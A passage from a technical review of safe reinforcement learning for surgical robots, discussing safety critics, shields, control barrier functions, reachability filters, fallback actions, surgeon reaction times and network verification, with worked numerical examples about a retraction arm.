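Constrained policy optimisation and related methods control an estimated average, so Shahid and colleagues go too far in writing that they "enforce" limits on force, workspace and collisions in surgical robotics. One of their examples is robotic ultrasound, where Duan and colleagues set a maximum force of 10 newtons. A policy could meet an average limit on time spent above 10 newtons and still briefly press with 30. Shahid and colleagues also warn that such force limits apply only to the task at hand.

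### Safety critics and recovery policies

A *safety critic* is a network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to a violation later on. Thananjeyan and colleagues train it to satisfy the equation

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γᵣ E[Q(s′, a′)]

where c is 1 if the current state s already violates the safety property and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γᵣ is a discount factor for risk. If γᵣ is 1 and each episode ends at the first violation, then Q is exactly the probability of a violation. With a smaller γᵣ, distant violations count for less.

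The system has a task policy, a *recovery policy* and a critic that estimates risk. The task policy proposes an action, and the robot carries it out if the critic's risk estimate is below a threshold. Otherwise, the recovery policy takes over, trained separately to choose actions that the critic rates as low-risk. All three networks continue to learn as the robot works. The critic and the recovery policy together form a learned action filter that already operates during training.

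If the critic is correct and the recovery policy always reduces the risk, the robot will stay out of states where violations are likely. Thananjeyan and colleagues do not prove that trained networks meet either condition, and they leave formal guarantees to future work.

The experiments used the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a common surgical robot. The robot had to bring its tool tip within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, guided only by images from an overhead camera. Before training, the critic learned from 6,000 recorded moves, 649 of which involved a violation. Over three training runs, the method achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method. But a robot can do well on this ratio and still hit the obstacles many times.

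On the real robot, none of the recorded violations happened while the recovery policy was in control, so the critic had wrongly rated the moves that caused them as safe. Even a perfect critic would have given little warning with the settings used. With a γᵣ of 0.55, a certain collision six decisions ahead has a risk of 0.55⁶, or about 0.028, which is below the threshold of 0.05. For an arm that makes 20 decisions a second, that leaves about a quarter of a second to react. In a simulated task of lifting a block without toppling its neighbours, the recovery policy was already in control during more than 95% of the violations, but it had taken over too late or chosen poor actions.

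The method also needs examples of violations, which Thananjeyan and colleagues collected by deliberately driving the tool toward the nearest obstacle. This is acceptable with plastic, but researchers cannot collect such data from a patient's arteries, so a critic for surgery would have to be trained on vessel tears in simulators or animal tissue.

### Results in surgical tasks

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Learn From Safe Experience* that existing reinforcement learning algorithms for surgical robots did not consider any safety requirements. Their method, safe experience reshaping, first learns the shape of the boundary that the tool must not cross. When the policy proposes an unsafe action, the software replaces it with a movement tangent to the boundary. The policy then trains on these corrected actions.

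Fan and colleagues compared the method with five others, including a reward penalty and a Lagrangian-type method, on three tasks that resembled surgery, including two-dimensional cutting and three-dimensional removal of damaged tissue. They report fewer violations, more successes and faster learning, but some violations remained. Moving along a flat surface is only approximately safe when the boundary curves. Inside a cavity with a radius of 10 mm, a 1 mm step along the flat surface ends about 0.05 mm past the wall. That error is small, but if the learned boundary is 3 mm from the real one, the correction guides the tool along the wrong surface.

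Work since then has been uneven. *Intuition-guided Reinforcement Learning for Soft Tissue Manipulation with Unknown Constraints* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that pulls tissue straight toward the desired shape while obstacles are far away, and switches to a soft actor–critic policy when it meets one. This limits the learned policy to part of the task, but that part is the most dangerous. *SSP* (2026) says that learned surgical policies, including the imitation-learning system SRT-H, often lack specific treatment of safety constraints, which is much the same complaint Fan and colleagues made two years earlier.

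This month, Zhang and colleagues published a direct comparison of penalties and constraints. In their simulation, a person and a robot push on the same instrument to guide it around a rigid obstacle. During training, either a second network or a fixed spring-like rule simulated the person. Some policies learned from penalties in the reward, while others learned under a constraint on the worst moment of a run, which prevented many safe steps from offsetting one collision.

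To train with such a constraint, the algorithm minimises the larger of the predicted worst intrusion into the safety margin and the amount by which the task cost exceeds an adjustable target. When the robot runs, the software searches for the lowest target at which the safety critics still predict enough clearance. This avoids the growing multiplier of the Lagrangian method, but the predictions still come from neural networks, so they can be wrong.

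Zhang and colleagues trained policies on a sphere and tested them on a shifted cube without further training. They also trained and tested policies on a hollow, perforated shell. The table compares the constrained policies with policies trained with penalties using a version of proximal policy optimisation.

| Share of time steps | Penalty | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Cube: tool overlaps the obstacle | 1.1% | 0% |
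| Cube: tool within 7.5 mm of the obstacle | 5.1% | 0% |
| Cube: tool within 10 mm of the planned path | 30.4% | 2.8% |
| Shell: tool overlaps the obstacle | 1.75% | 0% |
| Shell: tool within 7.5 mm of the obstacle | 4.3% | 0.25% |
| Shell: tool within 10 mm of the planned path | 79.6% | 35.9% |

The constrained policies avoided collisions by taking much wider detours, which might not fit inside a patient. The zero collision counts also come from few runs, with four trained policies for the cube and three for the shell, which each ran once. No policy got within the required 10 mm of the goal on the shell, although most missed that limit by about a millimetre or less. Another penalty-based method also had no collisions on the shell, but in two of its three runs the tool stopped about 25 cm short of the goal.

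Zhang and colleagues then had two people guide the simulated instrument around the sphere with a real handle, for 60 runs. Each of the two constrained policies succeeded in all ten of its runs without a collision, while one penalty-trained policy succeeded in only seven of ten. These results favour constraints over penalties, but the obstacle was rigid and simulated, and both people had supplied the data used to calibrate the handle.

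### Hazards that training never meets

No penalty or constraint can teach a policy about an event that never happens in training. Suppose that one episode in 10,000 contains a vessel in an unusual place. The probability that 10,000 independent episodes all miss it is

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

With 30,000 episodes, the probability of never meeting the unusual vessel falls to about 5%, but one or two encounters are rarely enough to change a network's behaviour. A single robotic arm would need about 35 days of non-stop work to complete 10,000 five-minute episodes. A simulator can run them much faster, but it includes the vessel only if a programmer added it.

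More episodes reduce this problem without removing it. A hard guarantee, meaning no violation in any covered case, is out of reach for a learner that has only its own trials to go on. The argument has five steps:

1. The learner has no prior knowledge. It chooses actions only on the basis of what it has tried and what happened.
2. In the current state, there is an action it has never tried, such as turning the grip by ten degrees.
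3. Two patients could respond identically to everything the arm has tried so far and differ only in their response to this action. In patient A, the turn gives a much better view. In patient B, it tears a hidden vessel.
4. The learner has the same data in both cases, so it tries the turn with the same probability in both.
5. If that probability is zero, the learner never finds the better view in patient A. If it is above zero, the learner injures patient B with that probability.

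A learner without prior knowledge must either avoid every untried action or risk an injury. At its first decision it has to take that risk, because every action is untried, including holding still.

The argument still applies if the policy is frozen after training. Positions and forces vary continuously, so the exact combination of state and action in a new patient has almost certainly never occurred before. Even if the arm has tried an action repeatedly without causing harm, that can be luck.

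### What prior knowledge can add

The argument assumes that the learner starts with no prior knowledge, so researchers avoid its conclusion by giving the learner some knowledge in advance. The safety guarantee is then only as reliable as that knowledge.

A developer can assume smoothness, meaning that similar actions have similar results. Suppose a 10 mm pull on the flap produces a force of 1 newton, and the developer knows that the force never rises by more than 0.3 newtons per millimetre. The arm can then pull another 3.3 mm without exceeding its limit of 2 newtons, even though it has never pulled that far. But if this patient's tissue stiffens to 0.5 newtons per millimetre, the extra 3.3 mm raises the force to about 2.7 newtons. The developer has to get the 0.3 figure from outside the trials, because an untried pull could always exceed it. The smoothness assumption is least reliable when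 tissue tears or slips, because its behaviour then changes suddenly.

Some methods use *Gaussian processes*, a statistical technique that predicts the results of untried actions with a margin of uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) notes that safe learning methods built on learned models generally also need a rough model of the system and a set of safe starting states with a backup controller. Even then, the guarantees usually hold only with high probability.

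Another option is to start from a policy already known to be safe. The robot explores only as far as it can still return to familiar, safe states, and the safe region grows as it learns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (Thananjeyan, 2022) proves strong guarantees for methods of this kind, assuming the system's dynamics are known apart from random variation. The guarantees depend heavily on that assumption, because a safe starting policy shows only that familiar actions are safe. To judge an unfamiliar action before trying it, the robot needs a model of what the action will do, which model-free learning was meant to avoid. A safe starting policy is also hard to find for the retraction arm, because neither freezing nor letting go is reliably safe.

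Oh and colleagues prove a stronger result, that a robot can learn the best safe policy without a single violation during training. They assume that every episode starts in a safe state and that a perfect action filter exists, one that blocks an action only if it could lead out of the safe set. Building this filter requires knowing which actions could lead out of the safe set, and the learner lacks that knowledge.

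Recorded examples of safe behaviour are a weaker form of prior knowledge. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning Training through Transformers Filtering*, Fiorino (2026) trained a network on expert runs and used it to restrict the learner's actions. This removed all unsafe steps from training in a simple grid world without randomness. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where the body's response varies, it greatly reduced but did not eliminate them. The diabetes result is more relevant to surgery, because living tissue also varies.

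Developers usually train in a simulator, which removes the need to explore safely. Fiorino argues that model-free constrained training inevitably violates its constraints while the policy learns, which restricts such training mainly to simulation. The developer instead assumes that the simulator includes every relevant hazard and that real tissue responds enough like simulated tissue. If the simulated vessels are never hidden under fat, a policy can meet its cost limit over millions of episodes without learning anything about hidden vessels.

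## Guarding the controller while it runs

A robot can be safer than the policy that controls it if a separate filter blocks the policy's unsafe actions before they take effect. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) trained policies in simulation that could still break safety limits when they ran without a filter. When a filter checked every action, the robots stayed within the limits at the end of training.

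A developer with a reliable filter doesn't have to prove that the neural network always chooses well. The filter can be much simpler than the network, and engineers can write its rules by hand. But the filter has to predict what an action could do, so it needs some of the modeling that model-free learning leaves out.

### Why a filter has to look ahead

A filter that blocks only the last step before an accident will often act too late. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, give the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h, one metre from the kerb. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can no longer stop it in time, so they call its state irrecoverable.

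The retraction arm has irrecoverable states too. Suppose it needs a tenth of a second to brake steadily from its top speed of 20 mm/s. It travels 1 mm while braking, so it will cross the limit if it is moving towards it at that speed and is less than 1 mm away.

The *safe set* contains the states from which the available actions can maintain the safety property forever. A filter has to keep the robot inside this set, which is smaller than the set of states that don't yet violate the property. Shields, control barrier functions and reachability-based filters find the safe set in different ways.

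### Shields

A shield works from a model with a finite number of states. For each state and action, the model lists everything the surroundings might do next. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a game against the surroundings, which software solves before the robot starts:

1. Mark every unsafe state as dangerous.
2. Also mark every state in which, whatever the robot does, the surroundings could force it into a dangerous state.
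3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no more states.

The unmarked states are the safe set. At each decision, the shield looks up the current state and allows only actions certain to lead to another safe state. It can either give the policy a list of allowed actions to choose from or replace the policy's chosen action if it isn't allowed.

A robot that starts in the safe set never reaches an unsafe state, as long as its surroundings never do anything missing from the model. The proof is that every safe state has at least one action that leads only to safe states, because otherwise step 2 would have marked that state.

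A very simple model of the retraction arm might track only the distance to the vessel, in whole millimetres. At each decision the tool moves 1 mm closer, stays put or retreats 1 mm, and then the patient's breathing may push the vessel up to 1 mm towards it. Distances below 2 mm are unsafe. At 4 mm, the shield allows all three actions. At 3 mm, it blocks moving closer, and at 2 mm it allows only retreat.

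If breathing could push the vessel 2 mm per decision, retreating from 2 mm would no longer be enough. Step 2 would mark 2 mm as dangerous, then 3 mm, then 4 mm, until no safe state was left. Könighofer and colleagues suggest relaxing the safety requirement, if possible, when no safe action exists. Here a real vessel moves a few millimetres and then comes back, so the developer could also improve the model to reflect that.

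The size of the model is a practical obstacle. The best methods can handle billions of states, but a model that tracks both the tool and one moving point on the vessel can have a trillion. At a resolution of 1 mm, a cube of tissue 10 cm wide contains a million possible positions for each. Developers can shrink the model by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety, such as the position of the surgeon's target.

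If assuming the worst case is too pessimistic, developers can use a probabilistic shield. It blocks an action if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps exceeds a threshold, even if the robot behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The threshold does not limit the risk of the whole run. Könighofer and colleagues describe a case in which one action has a 10% chance of disaster and the threshold is 10% over four steps. The shield allows the action every time because the robot could always behave safely afterwards, but a policy that chooses it four times in a row has a 34% chance of disaster.

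Shields can also help with learning. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone on a grid where a second drone tried to hit it. The shielded drone never crashed, even during training, and learned the task much faster than the unshielded one. In a second test with random wind, shields with thresholds of 3% and 5% led to higher rewards than no shield or a shield that allowed no risk.

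### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function measures how far the robot is from a limit. For the distance property, a natural choice is

h = distance to the vessel wall − 2 mm

which is positive while the arm keeps the property and zero at the limit. The filter also needs a model of how each action changes h. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes the filter as changing the proposed command as little as necessary to satisfy a condition on h. A common condition is

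rate of change of h ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant (unrelated to the discount factor). The tool may approach the limit, but more and more slowly as it gets closer. For many robots this condition is linear in the command, so a computer can find the nearest allowed command in milliseconds.

The theorem is that h never falls below zero if it starts at zero or above, the model is correct, and some available command always satisfies the condition. When the controller makes decisions at separate time steps, the condition can be a rule such as "lose at most 10% of the remaining distance per step". After n steps, h is at least 0.9ⁿ times its starting value, which is never negative.

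Suppose the tip of the retraction arm is 2 mm from the limit, and so 4 mm from the vessel. The 10% rule lets it move at most 0.2 mm closer to the limit in the next step. At 20 steps a second, this caps its approach speed at 4 mm/s. If it moves the full 0.2 mm, 1.8 mm remains and the cap falls to 3.6 mm/s. After a second at the maximum allowed speed, the tip is still 0.24 mm from the limit.

If the vessel moves towards the tool at 5 mm/s, the gap shrinks by 0.25 mm per step, more than the 0.2 mm allowed. The tool therefore has to retreat by 0.05 mm per step, or 1 mm/s. If the measured distance could also be wrong by 0.5 mm, the filter has to treat the 2 mm gap as 1.5 mm.

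| Tip measured at 2 mm from the limit | Exact distance | Distance uncertain by 0.5 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel still | approach at up to 4 mm/s | approach at up to 3 mm/s |
| Vessel approaching at 5 mm/s | retreat at 1 mm/s or more | retreat at 2 mm/s or more |

These figures are correct only if the model includes the vessel's movement. Suppose the filter measures the distance perfectly at each step but treats the vessel as still, and the policy always approaches as fast as it can. The tool then breaks the limit on the sixth step, after 0.3 seconds.

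New measurements can also break the guarantee. If the camera suddenly shows the vessel 1 mm closer than the previous estimate, h can fall from 0.5 mm to −0.5 mm although nothing has moved. *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for robots that use noisy sensors to detect an unknown number of moving objects around them. It proves that the robot's estimate stays in the safe set while the software predicts continuously, and derives a separate condition under which a sudden update preserves safety. It also reports tests of the method in simulation and under water.

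### Reachability-based filters

An engineer who chooses h by hand may overlook something, such as the distance the arm needs to brake. A reachability-based filter calculates the safe set from the model. Let g(s) be the current distance from the limit, s′ the next state, a the robot's action and w a disturbance such as breathing. The software solves the equation

V(s) = min( g(s), maxₐ min_w V(s′) )

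V(s) is the smallest distance the arm will ever have from the limit if it starts in state s, always acts as safely as possible, and always meets the worst possible disturbances. The safe set contains the states where V is zero or more. At each decision, the filter allows the proposed action if V would stay at zero or above under every disturbance in the model. Otherwise, it uses the action that keeps V highest under the worst disturbance.

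If V is exact, an arm that starts in the safe set stays there. The filter also restricts the policy as little as possible, because it blocks only actions that could lead out of the largest safe set. This method would mark the state of the car at the kerb as lost, because V accounts for braking.

The calculation grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values for each variable, three positions and three velocities already give a trillion states, and describing the shape of a flap of tissue can take hundreds of variables. Oh and colleagues point to neural networks that approximate V for systems as complex as walking robots and racing cars, but the theorem's guarantee does not automatically apply to an approximate V.

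At each decision, predictive filters simulate the proposed action and check that the robot could still return to a state already known to be safe. This avoids calculating the whole safe set in advance but takes more computation during the run.

### The model comes back

All of these hard guarantees depend on a model of the robot and the tissue, even if the policy that the filter checks never used one. Trial data can't replace the model, because a learner without prior knowledge would have to try unsafe actions to find out that they are unsafe.

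The filter's model can be cruder than a training simulator because it needs only limits on what could happen, not a prediction. For the distance property, the developer needs the top speeds of the tool and the vessel and the largest error in their positions. For the force property, they need an upper limit on how fast the force can rise.

Unmodelled movement is more dangerous than an error in the model's stiffness. Suppose the arm measures a pull of 1.5 newtons, 0.5 below its limit, and the 10% rule lets the force rise by 0.05 newtons in the next step. If the model gives a stiffness of 0.3 newtons per millimetre but the tissue has 0.5, the force rises by about 0.08 newtons. That breaks the 10% rule, but the arm still can't reach the limit this way, because it measures the force again at each step and adds less as it nears the limit. If breathing stretches the flap by 5 mm/s at 0.3 newtons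 per millimetre, however, it adds 0.075 newtons per step even when the arm is still, and the force soon passes the limit.

Könighofer and colleagues emphasise that a shield's guarantees are "always relative to the world model". No filter can protect a vessel that is missing from both the sensor data and the model. If the filter and the policy both get the vessel's position from the same camera, one misread image can give both the wrong position.

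### Filters that learn

Developers can also train the filter. The filter by Sue and colleagues has the same basic structure as the safety critic and recovery policy of Thananjeyan and colleagues. In training, the robot receives a small positive reward at every safe step, larger when it is further from danger, and a heavy penalty for entering an unsafe state. The penalty grows during the episode to cancel the effect of discounting. If learning is exact, a state's total future reward is positive if the state is safe and negative if it is irrecoverable. The filter allows the proposed action if its estimated value is above a threshold, and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest estimated value.

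Sue and colleagues prove that with the exact values and a threshold of zero, a robot in the safe set always stays there. The learned values contain errors, so the researchers raised the threshold. In a simulated driving task, the policy alone avoided violations in only 1.7% of episodes. With the filter and a threshold of about 67, it avoided them in all the test episodes and earned more reward than a Lagrangian method that also had no violations. A policy trained separately with proximal policy optimisation stayed safe in 98.8% of episodes when used with the same kind of filter. Sue and colleagues suspect the remaining failures came from randomness in the policy and the filter.

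They then tried the method on a soft silicone limb that bends when heated wires inside it contract. They trained the filter in a simulator fitted to recordings of random movements. The simulator's typical error was about 15 degrees, and the limb had to stay within 30 degrees. The limb stayed within this limit during one programmed sequence of movements, but only with a threshold of 90, which made the filter very cautious.

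A threshold higher than the largest error in the learned values would make the filter block any action that leads out of the safe set. But nobody knows the largest error in states that training didn't cover. Sue and colleagues acknowledge that their filter has no guarantee when the learned values are not optimal. Like tuning a penalty, finding a workable threshold on hardware may take failures.

Goodall and Belardinelli keep more of the filter fixed. An engineer supplies a simple backup controller and a set of states in which that controller is known to keep the robot safe. A Gaussian process learns how the robot moves and attaches a margin of uncertainty to its predictions. At each decision, the software predicts what would happen if the robot took the proposed action and then switched to the backup. It allows the action only if the whole predicted path, including the margin of uncertainty,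 avoids danger and ends in the backup's safe set.

If each decision has a tolerance of εₜ, the theorem limits the probability of a violation during the whole run to the sum of these tolerances. At one in 100,000 per decision, a value from the paper's experiments, the bound for the retraction arm's 6,000 decisions would be 6%. Lowering it to 0.01% would require a tolerance of one in 60 million. The method assumes that prediction errors are normally distributed. A tolerance that small requires this to hold about 5.5 standard deviations from the mean, which no realistic amount of data could confirm for living tissue.

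Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on ten simulated tasks. By the end of training, it had no violations on any of them, while two constrained-training methods still had some on most tasks. Early in training, however, the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates were inaccurate, and the filter let violations through. These early failures matter for surgery because every new patient's tissue is partly unfamiliar.

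On a simulated hopping robot with 11 state variables, the filter replaced the policy's action with the backup controller's at every step. The robot stayed upright and never broke a limit. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the method's practical performance depends critically on the backup controller and the size of its safe set.

### The Safety-guaranteed Surgical Policy study

*SSP*, a March 2026 paper by researchers from Shanghai, Hong Kong and the United States, applies barrier functions to surgical tasks. Its system, the Safety-guaranteed Surgical Policy, puts a filter around one of three controllers: a policy trained by demonstration-guided reinforcement learning, an imitation-learning policy, or a conventional path-following program.

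The filter needs to know how commands move the tool, and it learns this from 100 demonstrations per task. The model is a *neural ordinary differential equation*, a network that outputs the rate of change of the tool's position and angle. The researchers compare its predictions with what happened when the robot ran, and take the largest error as the uncertainty bound. The filter then requires

predicted rate of change of h − worst effect of model error + γh ≥ 0

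for every tool position within the measured error. A second barrier function keeps the tool close to states in the demonstrations, where the model should be most accurate.

The four simulated tasks were reaching a needle, picking it up, retrieving gauze and moving a block between pegs. The researchers placed a cylindrical or spherical forbidden zone in the workspace and ran each of the eight combinations of task and shape 60 times (20 runs for each of three random seeds). The table shows the results for the reinforcement-learning policy. A safe success is a run that completes the task without a collision.

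| Task and forbidden zone | Collisions, policy alone | Safe successes, policy alone | Safe successes with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach needle, cylinder | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Reach needle, sphere | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Retrieve gauze, cylinder | 72% | 12% | 68% |
| Retrieve gauze, sphere | 50% | 40% | 82% |
| Pick up needle, cylinder | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Pick up needle, sphere | 98% | 0% | 62% |
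| Move block, cylinder | 57% | 32% | 65% |
| Move block, sphere | 58% | 27% | 55% |

With the filter, the reinforcement-learning policy had no collisions in any of the eight settings. This is a large improvement, although 60 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of almost 5%. The paper also reports total successes, with or without collisions, but its figures for the filtered policies are copies of those for the unfiltered ones. For gauze with a sphere, it gives a total success rate of 74%, which is impossible if 82% of runs succeeded without a collision.

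The other two controllers did less well. Even with the filter, the imitation-learning policy collided in up to 18% of runs and the path follower in up to 17%. The theorem covers any policy inside the filter, so one of its assumptions must have failed in those runs, but the paper doesn't establish which. The size of the model error doesn't fully explain the pattern. The path follower collided most when reaching for a needle near a cylinder, but never when retrieving gauze near a cylinder, where the error was larger.

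The researchers moved the model and the policy unchanged to a da Vinci Research Kit and had the robot pick up needles and gauze with a forbidden zone in the way. The reinforcement-learning policy entered the zone in all ten trials without the filter and in none with it. With only ten trials, the filtered policy's true rate of entry could still be as high as 26%. The researchers also had the path follower cut around a forbidden sphere in an artificial lung. The filter added a few milliseconds of computation, which would fit easily into the 50 milliseconds between the retraction arm's decisions.

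The word "guaranteed" depends on several assumptions:

- **The error bound holds in future runs.** The bound is the largest error seen so far, and a new run can exceed it. If a developer takes the largest error from 60 runs and the next run is of the same kind, there is a one in 61 chance that it sets a new record. Staying near the demonstrations makes a large error less likely but doesn't rule it out.
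- **An allowed command always exists.** The filter has to satisfy both barrier functions at once, and near the edge of the demonstrated region they can conflict.
- **The condition holds between decisions.** The theorem is about continuous time, but the software chooses a new command only at intervals.
- **The forbidden zone is in the right place.** In every experiment it was a fixed shape with a known position. The researchers leave finding such zones with a camera to future work.

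The model also describes only the tool and not the tissue, so the theorem doesn't limit how hard the robot pulls or what happens to a vessel that moves with the flap. The study supports a narrower claim than its title suggests, namely that a filter can keep a surgical tool out of a fixed, known region much more reliably than the policy can alone.

In a test with the path follower, raising the filter's γ from 5 to 25 roughly halved the average distance from the forbidden zone, from 9.9 cm to 4.8 cm. A high γ leaves the robot less room to correct for delays and model errors, but a low γ can prevent it from finishing the task.

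### When stopping is unsafe

In the study's hardest setting, the filtered robot avoided collisions but failed to finish the task in 45% of runs. Stopping partway is harmless when the robot is handling a block on a peg, but a surgical robot may be holding tissue when it stops. Developers therefore have to choose a *fallback action* for when the filter blocks the policy or finds that the robot has already left the safe set. Könighofer and colleagues suggest braking or landing for vehicles, or the safest action available.

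Braking works less well for the retraction arm. Suppose the arm freezes while pulling with 1 newton on tissue with a stiffness of 0.3 newtons per millimetre. If the patient's next breath moves the body 5 mm away from the grip, the pull rises to 2.5 newtons, above the 2-newton limit. The arm could hold the force constant instead of the position, but it would then have to follow the tissue, possibly towards the vessel.

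A guidewire in an artery poses similar problems. A wire pushed into a bend stores energy like a spring, so its tip can overcome friction and jump forward after the motor stops. Pulling the wire back may scrape the artery wall or undo several minutes spent finding a path past a clot. Leaving it in place can obstruct a narrow artery.

In some tasks the safest choice is to finish the movement. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) describes a four-legged robot jumping across a 25 cm gap. The paper tests each filter in 1,000 simulated episodes, with random-looking pushes chosen to be as harmful as possible. A filter designed only to avoid failure rarely let the robot complete the jump. A second filter also steered towards the far side, and the robot often got there but could fall on landing. A filter that also accounted for landing and staying upright afterwards succeeded significantly more often than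 either. A surgical robot that has cut halfway through a vessel similarly can't make the patient safe by stopping.

A fallback for the retraction arm might lower the pull over two seconds, keep the flap off the surgeon's scissors and sound an alarm. The developer would have to show that this works from every state in which the filter might trigger it. States from which no fallback works don't belong in the safe set, so a poor fallback shrinks the region where the policy can operate.

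Repeated switching between the policy and its safety filter is another risk. Oh and colleagues mention earlier studies in which a policy trained without its filter kept proposing actions that the filter blocked, so the robot "chattered" at the boundary. An arm that did this while gripping tissue would tug at it repeatedly. Training the policy with the filter in place should reduce the problem.

### Hardware that limits force

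A grip that slips at 2 newtons enforces the force limit without a model of the tissue, and engineers can test it on a bench with a spring scale. It can wear out or stick, but engineers know how to measure these failures.

The soft vine-like robot for clot removal takes this approach further. It is a thin tube folded inside itself, and pressure pushes new material out at the tip while the rest stays still. This reduces friction against the vessel wall, and the soft body bends to follow the artery. Hawkes told The Current that the robot's safety comes from physics rather than from AI.

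The pushing force at the tip can't exceed the pressure multiplied by the tube's cross-sectional area. For a hypothetical tube 2 mm wide at a pressure of 100 kilopascals, the limit is about 0.3 newtons. No steering command could raise this limit, although a faulty pressure valve could.

*Eversion-based robots can enable safe access,steering and endoscopic imaging* (2026) describes a related robot for the space around the spinal cord, a growing sheath with an instrument inside. The sheath's outer surface stays still against the tissue, but the sheath and the instrument have to advance in step. If they don't, the instrument can lag behind or move too far ahead, and the sheath can bunch up at the base or the tip.

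Softness also protects against only some of the operation's risks. The vine robot has to deploy other tools to remove the clot, and those need their own limits. It will still use artificial intelligence to plan a route and make decisions during the procedure, so it could choose the wrong branch of an artery without piercing anything. Hawkes's group has not yet made it small enough for blood vessels. A slipping grip limits how hard the retraction arm can pull but can't keep its tip 2 mm from the vessel.

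### Can the surgeon take over in time?

The surgeon watching the robot is often the last safeguard. Suppose the filter fails while the tip is 4 mm from the vessel and moving towards it at 4 mm/s. If the surgeon takes one second to react, the tip travels 4 mm and touches the vessel. At the arm's top speed, it would travel 20 mm in that second.

One second is an assumption. Pfister, Lue and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of Reaction Response Time between Hand and Foot Controlled Devices*, tested how quickly 47 medical professionals at a microscope could release a switch by hand or by foot. Such a test measures the best case, because participants are waiting for a signal and already know what to do. A surgeon has to notice that the arm is misbehaving, decide to intervene, and take control of the flap, perhaps while holding scissors.

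*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* calls time the most crucial factor in such a hand-over and notes that researchers rarely assess it for automated surgical subtasks. A developer would therefore have to measure how long surgeons take to take control of the retraction arm while they are busy operating.

Experience may not make people intervene sooner. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), participants supervised a mobile robot in four scenarios and decided when to step in. Novices differed significantly in their timing from both intermediate and expert users. Novices relied on clear signs of trouble, such as the robot getting stuck near a wall, while people familiar with the robot gave it more time to solve the problem itself. A surgeon who has seen the arm recover many times might also wait, and at 4 mm/s the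 arm would travel another 2 mm for every half second of delay.

An earlier alarm can make up for a slow reaction. At 4 mm/s, it has to sound 4 mm before the limit, or 6 mm from the vessel, to leave one second to react. *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (2019) found encouraging evidence that detecting breaches of safety limits specific to each step of a task could warn surgeons before an accident. Its experiments covered only the removal of damaged tissue in a dry laboratory, with few trials and no expert surgeons. People also learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often.

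Attention is another limit. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline of performance over time on a task one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology. Estimates of its size and timing vary:

- *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which people detected 15% fewer targets after 30 minutes of a monotonous task.
- *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* puts the typical decline in the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15.
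- *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* notes that it can begin within five minutes if the task is demanding.

But *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* points out that the decline doesn't always appear. In *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, people supervising an automated system showed no direct loss of performance over time, although their brain activity changed.

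The retraction arm works for only five minutes, so fatigue from watching it is probably a smaller problem than the rarity of its failures. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* notes that people respond more slowly to rare targets and miss more of them. If the arm violates a property in one procedure in 167, a surgeon will seldom see this happen. The surgeon is also looking at the tissue under the flap, because the arm was meant to take over holding the flap. Laboratory studies of people who only watch a screen may therefore underestimate how long a surgeon takes to notice a failure.

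Rules requiring a person to supervise the robot can't shorten these times, but developers can slow the arm down, sound the alarm earlier, or give the surgeon a stop button within easy reach. The button triggers the fallback action, so it protects the patient only if that action is safe while the flap is under tension.

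## Proving properties of the trained network

An action filter checks each of the policy's choices while the robot works, but developers can also examine the network before anyone uses it. After training, when the network's numbers are fixed, a program called a verifier tries to prove that the network never gives a forbidden output for any input in a chosen range. No set of trials could cover the infinitely many inputs in that range, but a proof can, because the network consists only of multiplications, additions and simple functions.

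These proofs suit model-free learning because most of them need no model of the tissue. Without such a model, they can cover only the network's output, not how the tissue responds.

### Input regions and output properties

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, define the basic problem with a network f, a set of inputs X and a set of unsafe outputs Y. The claim to prove is

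for every x in X, f(x) is not in Y

For the retraction arm, X might contain every combination of sensor readings with a measured vessel distance below 5 mm, and Y might contain every command that moves the tip closer to the vessel.

The verifier can find a proof or a *counterexample*, an input in X for which the output is in Y. It may also give no answer if the calculation is too coarse or time runs out. Developers can use counterexamples to find what the policy has learned wrongly and retrain it.

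### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. Its output is a speed in millimetres per second:

speed = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the developer wants to prove that the speed never exceeds 1.5 mm/s. *Interval propagation* does the network's arithmetic on whole ranges instead of single numbers:

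1. x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1.
2. x₁ + x₂ − 1 also lies between −1 and 1, so the second ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1.
3. The speed therefore lies between 0 and 2.

The upper bound of 2 is correct but too loose to prove that the speed stays below 1.5. The first ReLU reaches 1 only when x₂ is 0, and the second only when x₂ is 1. Interval propagation ignores this shared dependence on x₂ and adds the two maximums, although the true maximum speed is 1.

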